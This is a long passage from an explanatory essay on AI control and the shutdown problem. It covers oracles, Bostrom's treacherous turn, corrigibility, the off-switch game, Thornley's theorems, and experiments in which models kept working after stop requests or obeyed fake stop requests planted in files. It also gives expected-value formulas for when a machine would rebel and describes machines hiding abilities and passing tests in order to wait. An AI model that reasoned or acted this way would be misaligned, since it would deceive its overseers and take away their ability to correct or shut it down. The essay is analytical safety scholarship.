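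An "oracle", a machine that only answers questions, is a compromise of this kind. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). The case for an oracle is that people stay in charge of every action. They choose the question, can take a year to study the answer, and can decline to use it. They could also ask for help with alignment itself, as Good had hoped to do with his docile machine. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted machine but could still be dangerous.

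One danger is that an oracle that wanted to escape could give advice whose real purpose its readers failed to see, as Vinge's prisoner did. Restricting it to answering "yes" or "no" would leave it little room for persuasion, but twenty such answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, as in the game of twenty questions. If a chemist relied on twenty answers to find the right molecule, the oracle could use them to lead him to the wrong one.

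The goal of answering well might also give an oracle a reason to act outside its box. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computers to find the answer. The damage comes from the machine's search, even though the answer itself would have been harmless. An oracle is therefore safe only if it aims to answer with the resources it has, and giving it that aim is an alignment problem.

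### Waiting as a choice

All of these safeguards would be easier to trust if people could watch the machine for a few years first. Bostrom's argument against relying on this begins with a remark in his 2012 paper. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might help people as long as that is the best way to get more digits. If it later expects to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behavior will change immediately. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn.

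He described the choice in words, but some made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose that a machine puts a value of 100 on winning, which means escaping human control for good. It puts a value of 0 on getting caught and 30 on continuing to cooperate. If its chance of winning is *p*, an attempt is worth 100 × *p* on average. The machine does better by turning when

100 × *p* > 30, or *p* > 30 percent.

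If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, it is worth 20, so the machine cooperates. If the chance rises to 40 percent, the attempt is worth 40, so the machine turns against its operators, even though its goals have not changed. In general, if *W* is the value of winning, *C* the value of cooperating and *F* the value of failing, the machine turns when *p*, its chance of success, exceeds (*C* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*).

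| Situation | Winning | Cooperating | Getting caught | Turns when its chance passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| People reward cooperation well | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Getting caught is very costly to it | 100 | 30 | −100 | 65% |
| It expects people to replace it soon | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| It has an almost limitless use for resources | 10,000 | 30 | 0 | 0.3% |

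Incentive methods work by raising the threshold, as in the second and third rows. The last row shows why Bostrom thought they might require very large rewards. A machine that could use a galaxy's worth of matter might gamble on a tiny chance of getting it, and people have nothing comparable to offer.

The value of cooperating also includes the chance to turn against humans later. Suppose the machine has a 40 percent chance of winning today but expects a 90 percent chance next year. Waiting is worth almost 90, provided nothing goes wrong in the meantime, so the machine waits even though its chance today already exceeds the original threshold of 30 percent. A patient machine that is growing stronger could therefore wait until it was nearly sure to win.

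This makes good behavior weak evidence of good goals. Suppose people initially think a machine is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that a friendly machine would pass every test. If a hostile machine had a one in five chance of giving itself away in each test, it would pass ten in a row only about 11 percent of the time. After ten passes, people could lower their estimate that the machine is hostile from 50 percent to about 10 percent. But a hostile machine that is waiting for a better chance would also pass every test. The tests couldn't distinguish it from a friendly one, so the estimate should stay at 50 percent however many tests the machine passes.

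Real machines would fall somewhere between these cases, because waiting takes skill. The machine has to understand that people are testing it, know what they hope to see and never make a mistake. Good behavior is therefore much better evidence about a machine that can't do this than about one that can. Bostrom expected a capable machine to also hide its abilities, for instance by deliberately failing some of the harder tests. Researchers have since begun to study what people can learn from tests as a separate subject.

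Traps such as the fake internet connection are meant to get round this problem by making the machine believe that its chance has come. They can also deter escape attempts. If the machine suspects that half of all apparent opportunities are traps, it will put the chance of success for an escape that looks 50 percent likely to succeed at only 25 percent, and under the numbers in the first row it stays put. But this suspicion also makes a trap less likely to reveal what the machine would do if it were sure the opportunity was real.

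Bostrom worried that experience with ordinary machines would make people overconfident. He imagined decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. The public concludes, from good data, that smarter machines are safer. Then researchers build a much more general system, test it in a box and find that it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. This seems to confirm the public's conclusion, but all the evidence comes from machines that could not have overpowered humans if they had tried.

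The turn can happen without a plot. In another of his examples, a machine has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being helpful and making money. Later it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain, which serves the goal better. Until it thinks of this, it has no hostile plan to hide, so a tripwire that looks for deception would correctly find none, even if it could read the machine's mind perfectly.

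Bostrom also pointed out that a hostile machine might accept its own destruction if it expected the developers to build a successor with similar goals. It could even fail in a way that taught them a false lesson and made them trust the successor more.

All this assumes that the machine loses little by waiting. An impatient machine, which cares much less about next year than about today, gains little from a better chance later. So does a machine that expects its developers to retrain it next week, because its present goals may not survive until then. Either might put the value of cooperating at 5, as in the fourth row of the table, and make its attempt as soon as its chance of success passed 5 percent. The attempt would fail about 95 percent of the time, and people would then have their warning shot.

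The same arithmetic is a problem for Bostrom's view even in the original example. If the machine's chance of success rises slowly and it turns against people just after that chance passes 30 percent, it will fail about 70 percent of the time. People would get no warning only if hostile machines waited until they were nearly certain to succeed, or became powerful so quickly that they skipped the stage at which an attempt would probably fail.

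### One chance

Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that it looks as though "we will only get one chance" to solve the control problem. His reason was that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

Bostrom expected many AI projects to fail in ways that would allow another attempt, such as running out of money or producing machines that never became superintelligent. He called these failures "benign" and called a failure "malignant" if it involved an existential catastrophe. A malignant failure rules out another attempt, so there can be at most one. It also requires a lot of success, since only a project that got most things right could build a machine powerful enough to cause it. People might therefore have a long record of benign failures and no experience of malignant ones.

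*Reason* magazine's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, attributes the single chance to the machine's resistance to changes in its final goals once it is running, which means people must get those goals right beforehand. That explains why there may be only one chance *with a given machine*. For humanity to have only one chance overall, the machine must also be able to stop everyone else. In Bostrom's terms, it needs a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it could take over the world if it tried.

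He argued that the first superintelligence might well get such an advantage, depending on how fast it rose. In his model, the speed at which a machine's intelligence grows equals the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the work, but once the machine does most of it, every improvement also increases the effort. Growth then becomes exponential if improvement gets no harder, or continues at a constant rate if improvement gets harder as quickly as the machine gets better. Bostrom thought an explosive rise likely, but nobody had measured how the difficulty would change near the human level.

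The speed of the rise to superintelligence matters because a fast rise turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the step from human level to superintelligence takes a week, the leader's machine has been superintelligent for almost half a year before the rival's machine begins the same step. If the step takes ten years, six months is only a twentieth of it, and the leader's machine has to deal with others nearly as capable as itself. Bostrom accepted that laws and penalties might then restrain it, though he thought keeping several projects level would take careful coordination unless the rise was slow. Later critics of the claim that there is only one critical attempt based their case mainly on gradual development among many systems.

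Speed also determines whether people would see a failed rebellion before a successful one. If a machine's chance of winning rises from 5 percent to 95 percent in a week, it may spend less than a day in the range where it would be tempted to rebel but would probably lose. If the same rise takes ten years and involves thousands of machines, some of them impatient, at least one would very likely rebel too early.

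## 2015–2024: why an off switch may not be enough

A rebellion that came too early would warn people that a machine was dangerous, but the warning would help only if they could still switch the machine off. The off switch has to work mechanically, the machine has to leave it alone, and people have to be able to manage without the machine once it stops. A train's emergency brake can be no help for similar reasons, because its cable has snapped, because someone is blocking the handle, or because the train is in a burning tunnel and shouldn't stop there.

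Most of the research concerns whether a machine would leave its off switch alone. *The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thornley (2024), contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind, with a machine that has information about its off switch and can interfere with it. MuZero has no information about being shut down and no way to prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. For the other machine, the outcome also depends on its goals.

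### What a correctable machine would do

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong gave the problem its standard form and listed four requirements for a corrigible agent.

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
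4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself.

A machine that met only the first requirement could still escape correction. It might leave the switch alone but persuade everyone that they didn't need to press it, or build a successor with no switch and then let them turn off the original.

Soares and colleagues wanted a machine with no incentive to deceive its programmers or block the off switch. They rejected the obvious remedy of penalizing such behavior because a machine that gains from misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover, much as a company looks for gaps in the tax code.

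"Corrigibility" (2015) examines a small version of the problem, with one machine and one shutdown button. The machine should stop when someone presses the button, and should have no reason to prevent or cause a press. Any machines it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the original machine should do its ordinary job as well as it can.

### Paying a machine not to mind

Suppose a machine expects to gain 10 units of value from continuing its work, and its designers promise it a fixed reward for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the reward is 2, the machine loses 8 units when the button is pressed, so it has a reason to prevent that. If the reward is 50, it has a reason to get people to press the button, and Soares and colleagues warned that it might deliberately do harm to alarm them into pressing it. If the reward is 10, it has no reason to do either.

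*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, defends giving a machine the goal of being shut down. If such a machine found a way to escape human control, it would shut itself down and harm no one. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

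A fixed reward of 10 also stops being enough if the machine's prospects improve. If it comes to expect 1,000 from its work, it again has a reason to resist. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed removing that reason by making an AI indifferent to being destroyed. In his example, a guard keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could defeat this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

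To make a machine indifferent, the designers adjust its compensation as its prospects change. Let *N* be the value of its ordinary work and *S* a score for how well a shutdown goes. The machine then maximizes

- *N*, if nobody presses the button;
- *S* + *f*, if somebody does, where *f* = E[*N* if nobody presses] − E[*S* if somebody presses].

E is the average the machine expects. The compensation *f* cancels the expected value of *S* and replaces it with the value of the work the machine would otherwise have done. The machine therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and will not give up any of its work to change the chance of a press. After a press it still shuts down properly, because *f* is then constant and the machine can raise its total only by increasing *S*.

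But the machine also has no reason to keep its switch working. Soares and colleagues imagined it starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that halts the machinery when someone presses the switch, or slightly cheaper software that ignores it. With made-up numbers, the machine compares the two like this.

| | Software that ignores the button | Software that obeys it |
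|---|---|---|
| Value of the work if nobody presses | 10 | 9.99 |
| Score for the shutdown if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Compensation | 1,010 | 9.99 |
| Total if somebody presses | 10 | 9.99 |

To save a hundredth of a unit, the machine chooses the software that ignores the button. Lowering the score for a failed shutdown, even to minus a million, doesn't help, because the compensation rises to match. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds however small the saving and however bad the failed shutdown.

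They found another fault, which they called managing the news. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case would be worth 10, and the compensation would raise the pressed case to 10 as well. The machine therefore builds the arm, because it then expects 10 instead of 5. A more powerful machine might similarly take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

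Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a solution. They couldn't just tell the machine to preserve its off switch above all else, because it might then use enormous resources to check the switch repeatedly, like Bostrom's paperclip machine.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took a different approach, in which the machine tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. When the person reaches for the switch, the machine learns something about what she wants.

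In the game, a robot has a plan that is worth *U* to a human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a range of guesses. It can carry out the plan immediately, which includes disabling the switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, meaning that it shows her the plan and lets her decide whether to switch it off. A perfect judge stops the plan exactly when *U* is negative. The three options are therefore worth

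- acting: E[*U*]
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: E[max(*U*, 0)].

The larger of *U* and 0 is never less than either, so its average can't be lower than the value of acting or of switching off. Deferring is therefore never the worse choice, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

For example, suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the owner would be glad (worth +10) and a 30 percent chance that she needs them (worth −20). Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot asks first, she lets it throw out the papers if she doesn't need them and stops it if she does, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the owner knows whether she needs the papers.

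If lightning might turn the robot off, the robot would learn nothing about the papers from it and would have no reason to allow it. It therefore matters how reliable the owner's judgment is. Suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

Deferring is worth more than acting, which has a value of 1, as long as the owner's error rate, *e*, is below 6/13, or about 46 percent. So the robot should defer even to an owner who is wrong 40 percent of the time.

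The flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that a person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics.

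### When the machine is sure of itself

Now suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the owner wants the papers gone. Acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. Deferring gains the robot only 0.2 even if she never errs, and the robot does better by ignoring her if she is wrong more than about 2 percent of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deference ends |
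|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A machine that is confident its plan is good has little to learn from letting a person decide whether to stop it, and it risks losing more through her mistakes. If it is 99 percent confident, nearly all the expected loss comes from the chance that she stops a good plan.

A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. The danger is that a machine may be more confident than its evidence justifies. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure about the papers when its evidence justifies only 70 percent, and the owner errs 10 percent of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring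 about 8.9, so it acts. At the justified 70 percent, acting is worth 1 and deferring 5.7.

Making the machine doubt everything doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with too little confidence is easy to correct but does little good, and that it loses more of its usefulness when it has more options. A more intelligent machine could also defer less, even if its confidence is justified. As its plans become harder to follow, people will make more mistakes in judging them, while the machine may have good reason to be surer of itself.

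### Learning without asking

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what its owner wants only by giving her the chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this is an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information about her wishes, it might disable its switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself whether to act.

The household robot could disable its switch, read the owner's letters for a week and work out which papers she needs. If it learned this perfectly and lost nothing in the process, its plan would be worth 7, the same as deferring to a perfect judge. Deferring to an owner who errs 10 percent of the time is worth only 5.7. So the robot has a reason to disable the switch while it is still unsure, because it expects to know more later.

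Once a machine has learned everything it can about what people want, their attempts to stop it tell it nothing new, so it has no further reason to defer to them. AI alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Designers might try to build a machine that can't learn people's wishes by watching them, but it would then also learn nothing when they reached for the off switch.

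A machine that has correctly learned what people want may do no harm if it stops deferring to them. The off switch matters most when the machine has learned the wrong thing, which can happen if its designers left the right answer out of the possibilities it considers. In an example from Soares and colleagues, designers tell a machine to maximize people's inner satisfaction and leave it to discover what satisfies them. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and try to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal.

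*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017, revised 2018) shows how much damage such an error can do. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. Nine times in ten, the machine has the right formula for her values. One time in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine values the −50 outcome at +54.

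One time in twenty, the machine is faulty and the risky action is actually worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The faulty machine always takes that action and ignores the human's order to shut down, because nothing she could tell it about her wishes would make stopping look better. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does.

Carey then changed the machine so that it always obeyed a shutdown order, whatever it believed. The human could now ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it did anything else, and her average result rose to 0.9. But when Carey gave the machine a way to bypass the point at which the human could press the switch, the faulty machine took it. The switch still worked, but the human never got to use it, and her average result became negative again.

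Carey argued that an off switch should work even if the designers have made mistakes elsewhere, because that is when people need it most. He proposed a small shutdown module that could override the rest of the machine, with code simple enough for people to verify. Even if its goals were wrong, the machine would also need to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system, but he did not build one.

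### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asked which machines would interfere with their shutdown buttons, without assuming that they maximize a numerical utility. In his setting, a machine can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. For example, suppose the chance of a press is 50 percent if the machine leaves the button alone, 10 percent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 percent if it tries to cause one. If the machine values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, it will try to prevent a press, because that is worth 9.4 on average, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to cause a press.

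Thornley's First Theorem generalizes this example. Under certain conditions, a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Most of the conditions are ordinary consistency requirements, such as that a machine that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed condition is that the machine cares about tampering with the button only because of what happens as a result.

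This result would not apply to a machine with no preference between staying on and shutting down, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful machines will often have a preference. A machine that runs a company well has to distinguish between outcomes that differ only slightly, so it will rarely rate staying on and shutting down as equally good.

According to the Third Theorem, machines patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence whether their off switch is pressed later, and more patient machines will give up more. Suppose a machine would lose 100 units of value if the switch were pressed ten years from now. If it values each year half as much as the year before, it will give up less than 0.1 units today to prevent the press. If it discounts each year by only 1 percent, it will give up as many as 90 or so. But people would want a patient machine for work such as building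 a railway or developing a drug.

The theorems don't rule out a solution, because a machine that violates one of their conditions might not interfere with the button. Thornley suggested looking for a condition whose violation would help and that designers could train a useful machine to violate. At first glance, he found none that clearly met both requirements.

Thornley's later answer relies on what he calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar bills will take whichever comes with an extra cent. But someone with a preferential gap between becoming a nurse and becoming a gardener won't choose gardening just because it pays a dollar more a year. A machine with such a gap between running for a short time and running for a long time would not resist shutdown to get a slightly better long run. *Why AI Safety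 Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that safety requires such gaps, along with the uncertainty of the off-switch game.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others put the idea into practice by training small programs to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The programs moved around a grid collecting coins, and could make the game longer by stepping on a button. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for making each game length equally likely. The programs learned to do both nearly perfectly.

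Thorstad objects that training a program to be neutral about how long a game lasts imposes a high "safety tax", meaning that the program performs worse in return for safety. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary program learns to choose the long game and collects 100 coins. A program trained to be neutral collects 50.5 on average, because it chooses the short game half the time.

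The objection is reasonable, since a household robot with no preference about how long it ran might not recharge itself. But some loss of usefulness is hard to avoid, because a program that always prolongs the game to collect more coins has the preference that could lead it to resist shutdown.

### Would a machine ignore an urgent request?

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show a risk of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on the request, and Thornley's setting contains no requests. If people urgently ask a machine to stop, they give it evidence that something terrible may happen if it continues. A machine that cared even moderately about people would then have a reason to shut down, and might also object to disobeying them. Thorstad thinks a machine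 that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorems as proof that machines will resist. But the criticism depends on the machine caring about people, and a machine with badly wrong goals may not. The dog also has a much stronger owner who feeds him, so his obedience is little evidence of what he would do if he were stronger than his owner.

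Thorstad similarly criticizes a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assumed that training is equally likely to give a machine any goal that fits its behavior so far, and found that in some new situations most of those goals would favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers that trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases, so a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

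### How current systems respond

Current AI systems sometimes keep working when people tell them to stop. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models kept working in 88 to 95 percent of runs. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models no longer resisted at all once the instructions explained how they should shut themselves down. At least some of the apparent resistance therefore came from unclear instructions.

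*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. It inserted a request to stop into recorded sessions of AI programs doing software work. Each of seven models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any one model on one set was 11.7 percent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B.

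Some models kept working after confirming the signature. Kimi K3, for example, verified a request and then postponed its shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. This resembles the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish what caused its behavior. Their tests also involved no serious harm and no attempts to disable a real switch, so the results are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

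The tests also exposed a practical problem with obedience, since a machine that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. It needs a reliable way to tell who is giving the order. When the researchers removed the signature check, Qwen's non-compliance rate on the same set rose to 47.5 percent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 percent. The researchers also hid 32 fake stop requests in files that the models read while they worked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of them, while Qwen stopped for none.

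### A switch that people cannot afford to use

Even if the switch works and the machine doesn't interfere with it, people may be unable to do without the machine. Soares and colleagues raised a small version of this problem. A machine might be using cranes to put up a building when someone presses the button. If it stopped controlling the cranes at once, they could endanger people nearby. If it first had to make the site safe or take the building down, parts of it would have to stay on for hours or days.

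The same difficulty is larger for a society. Suppose a machine runs a city's water supply, and the engineers begin to suspect that it has a fault that would do $50 million of damage. In the first year the old staff are still there, and shutting the machine off and switching to manual control costs $10,000. Comparing only the costs, the engineers should shut it off if they think the chance of the fault is above 0.02 percent. Ten years later the staff have retired, nobody has maintained the manual valves, and a shutdown would cost $1 million. The engineers should now wait until they think the chance is above 2 percent, which is a hundred times higher.

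A machine can become harder to turn off without tampering with its switch, just by doing its job well, because people stop maintaining the alternatives. A machine with the wrong goals could benefit from this without breaking a rule or telling a lie. The dependence can also spread beyond the machine's owner. A laboratory that pauses one model, as some did in 2026, may have another to offer its customers, but a country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all rely on the same system has no substitute.

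This obstacle has ordinary remedies. The city could keep enough trained staff to run the pumps by hand and have them practice one weekend a month. It could also buy a second system from a different company, although the two might share the same fault. These precautions cost money every year, and a city that never needs them will be tempted to cut them, particularly after a decade without a failure.

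## 2014–2023: what the prison and chimpanzee analogies show

When Max Tegmark, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell wrote for the general public about losing control of a more capable machine, they used analogies, which are easier to picture than theorems about shutdown buttons. Tegmark imagined young children guarding an imprisoned adult, while Bostrom and Russell pointed to the apes, whose future now depends on humans.

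### The prisoner who wants to help

Tegmark (2017), an MIT physicist, told the prison story in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*. A mysterious disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you. A group of kindergartners has locked you in a prison cell and given you the task of helping humanity flourish.

You can tell the children what to do through the bars, but this is slow. They are afraid you will escape, so they refuse anything that looks risky. They won't let you out to show them how to plant food, and written instructions are no use until you have taught them to read. They won't bring you power tools to demonstrate, because they can't tell which ones would help you break out. Tegmark bets that you would try to escape even if you also wanted the children to flourish.

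| In the story | In the machine case |
|---|---|
| The only surviving adult | A superintelligence |
| The kindergartners | Its developers and operators |
| The cell | The box, with its few channels to the outside |
| The task of helping humanity flourish | The goal the developers gave it |
| The children's refusals | Safety rules that also block useful work |
| The motive: the task would go faster outside | The same |

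Vinge's prisoner, locked in a house by slow-thinking masters, presumably wants freedom for himself, while Tegmark's prisoner wants it because the children will soon be hungry. Premise 3 says that a machine has reason to resist control if its goals differ from people's. Tegmark's story is more troubling because his prisoner has the goal his guards gave him and disagrees with them only about how to achieve it.

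Suppose 60 percent of the children would survive the winter if he advised them from his cell, and 95 percent if he were free. If he tried to escape and failed, they would stop listening to him and only 30 percent would survive. The rule for Bostrom's treacherous turn implies that he should try to escape once his chance of success exceeds (60 − 30) / (95 − 30), or about 46 percent. So a selfless prisoner waits for a good enough opportunity, just as a hostile one would.

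If he really is selfless, his escape is good for the children. Control in the wide sense, which requires only that a system act as people would wish, has not failed. But the children can't tell whether he is selfless. An adult who meant to use them as servants would also talk about food and the coming winter, and if they would open the door for a selfless adult, they would open it for him too.

The prisoner is also very sure of himself, like the household robot that was 99 percent certain its owner wanted her papers thrown out. He has good reason to be sure about how to grow potatoes, but less reason to be sure whether the children would rather live in one big house or stay with their brothers and sisters. He would learn something about that by listening to them. The story is persuasive partly because Tegmark chose a task in which the guards' objections are nearly always mistaken.

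### Apes that depend on people

Unlike the kindergartners in the prison analogy, who have a lock, apes have no control over people. In his 2014 book, Bostrom observed that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws than people, but people have cleverer brains, so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He thought our own fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. In his 2015 TED talk (transcribed by DigitalCast), he made the same point about chimpanzees, which he said are about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man.

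Russell named the comparison "the gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Emmons quotes, he defined it as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He wrote that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what people "deign to allow".

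The biological differences are small compared with the difference in power. Humans share about 98.8 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and about 98.4 percent with gorillas, according to Southern Cross University. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, according to The New York Review of Books, though still more than three times as large as expected for a mammal of its size. Yet there are more than 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, a ratio of more than 20,000 to one.

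People reached this position by clearing forests for crops and timber and hunting some chimpanzees for meat, not out of hatred for them. A farmer who fells a stand of trees may be fond of chimpanzees and have no idea that any lived there. People have also helped mountain gorillas, whose numbers have grown since the 1980s because governments and conservationists protected them, but the gorillas had no say in that either.

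The ape analogy fits a gradual loss of influence better than an escape from a box. Humans never broke out of confinement, and apes did not lose control on a particular day or through a guard's mistake.

### Ants that get their wish

The weaker side might be safe if it could decide what the stronger side wanted. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, examines this idea in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as ants themselves would understand it, and asks whether the ants would be well served. He answers with seven short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants.

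| What the humans do, or may do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|
| 1. Build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, and learn nothing else | A disease kills many colonies and nobody knows why |
| 2. Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | The humans farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3. Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | The humans identify a deadly fungus and the colonies still collapse |
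| 4. Give information, but never act | The ants learn where food is, but cannot grasp what an infection is |
| 5. Act on their own theories, but only in ways the ants recognize | The humans lead infected ants away, but may not make an antifungal drug |
| 6. Anything that leaves the anthill and its surroundings unchanged | The humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants, which must stay on Earth |
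| 7. Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council of humans argues over what that is |

The fourth memoir is another example of an oracle, a machine that may only answer questions. The second resembles the boat that circled for points, except that the boat's designers could see at once what had gone wrong. Nobody could explain an anteater farm to an ant, even afterwards. Conitzer suspects that people, like the ants, would be unable to find out what had happened to them.

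If the ants restrict humans to actions that ants understand, they lose the antifungal drug, the help they need most, but if they also allow actions they don't understand, humans make the decisions. In the seventh memoir, the council has some ants accelerated to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The council believes that ants would probably want this. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer to what ants would want, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

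Conitzer concedes that the ant analogy is "very much broken" as an account of how such a situation could arise, because ants could never have shaped human goals, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would create the machine. He uses it only to ask what success would look like. He also considers a smaller gap, in which a superintelligence is only slightly ahead of the best human expert in each subject and people could follow its reasons with enough effort. He finds it more plausible that a machine would be vastly better than people at some things, such as engineering, and worse at others. As evidence that some things may lie beyond human understanding, he notes that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery.

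That example also counts against him, because people can often judge a result without understanding how it came about. Physicists without an intuitive grasp of quantum theory have used it to design lasers and transistors, and they can tell whether a laser works. A farmer in 1700 knew nothing about viruses, but he could have told a visiting doctor that he wanted his children to survive smallpox. Conitzer's worry is more convincing for choices nobody has imagined yet. The same farmer could not have said whether he wanted a company to store his children's DNA, so a doctor answering for him would have had to guess.

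### Apes did not design humans

Gorillas never had the chance to choose what humans would be like, but the people who build a superintelligence have a chance to shape it. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024) contrasts the pure chance that produced humans with the deliberate construction of machines. Bostrom himself wrote that humans have one advantage, because "we get to make the first move".

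Designing the more intelligent party helps only to the extent that the designers can get what they intend. If gorillas had been able to design humans, they might have asked for a species that loved gorillas, and they might have ended up in well-run zoos. The developers of current AI systems have a similar problem, because good behavior in training does not show which goal a system has learned.

Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), supported this reply with an analogy from evolution. He argued that even if people bred squirrels to reproduce well, much cleverer squirrels might still invent birth control. Humans invented it, although evolution had selected their ancestors for having offspring. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose work Soares was criticizing, answered that evolution and machine learning are different processes with different causes, so facts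 about one do not support conclusions about the other.

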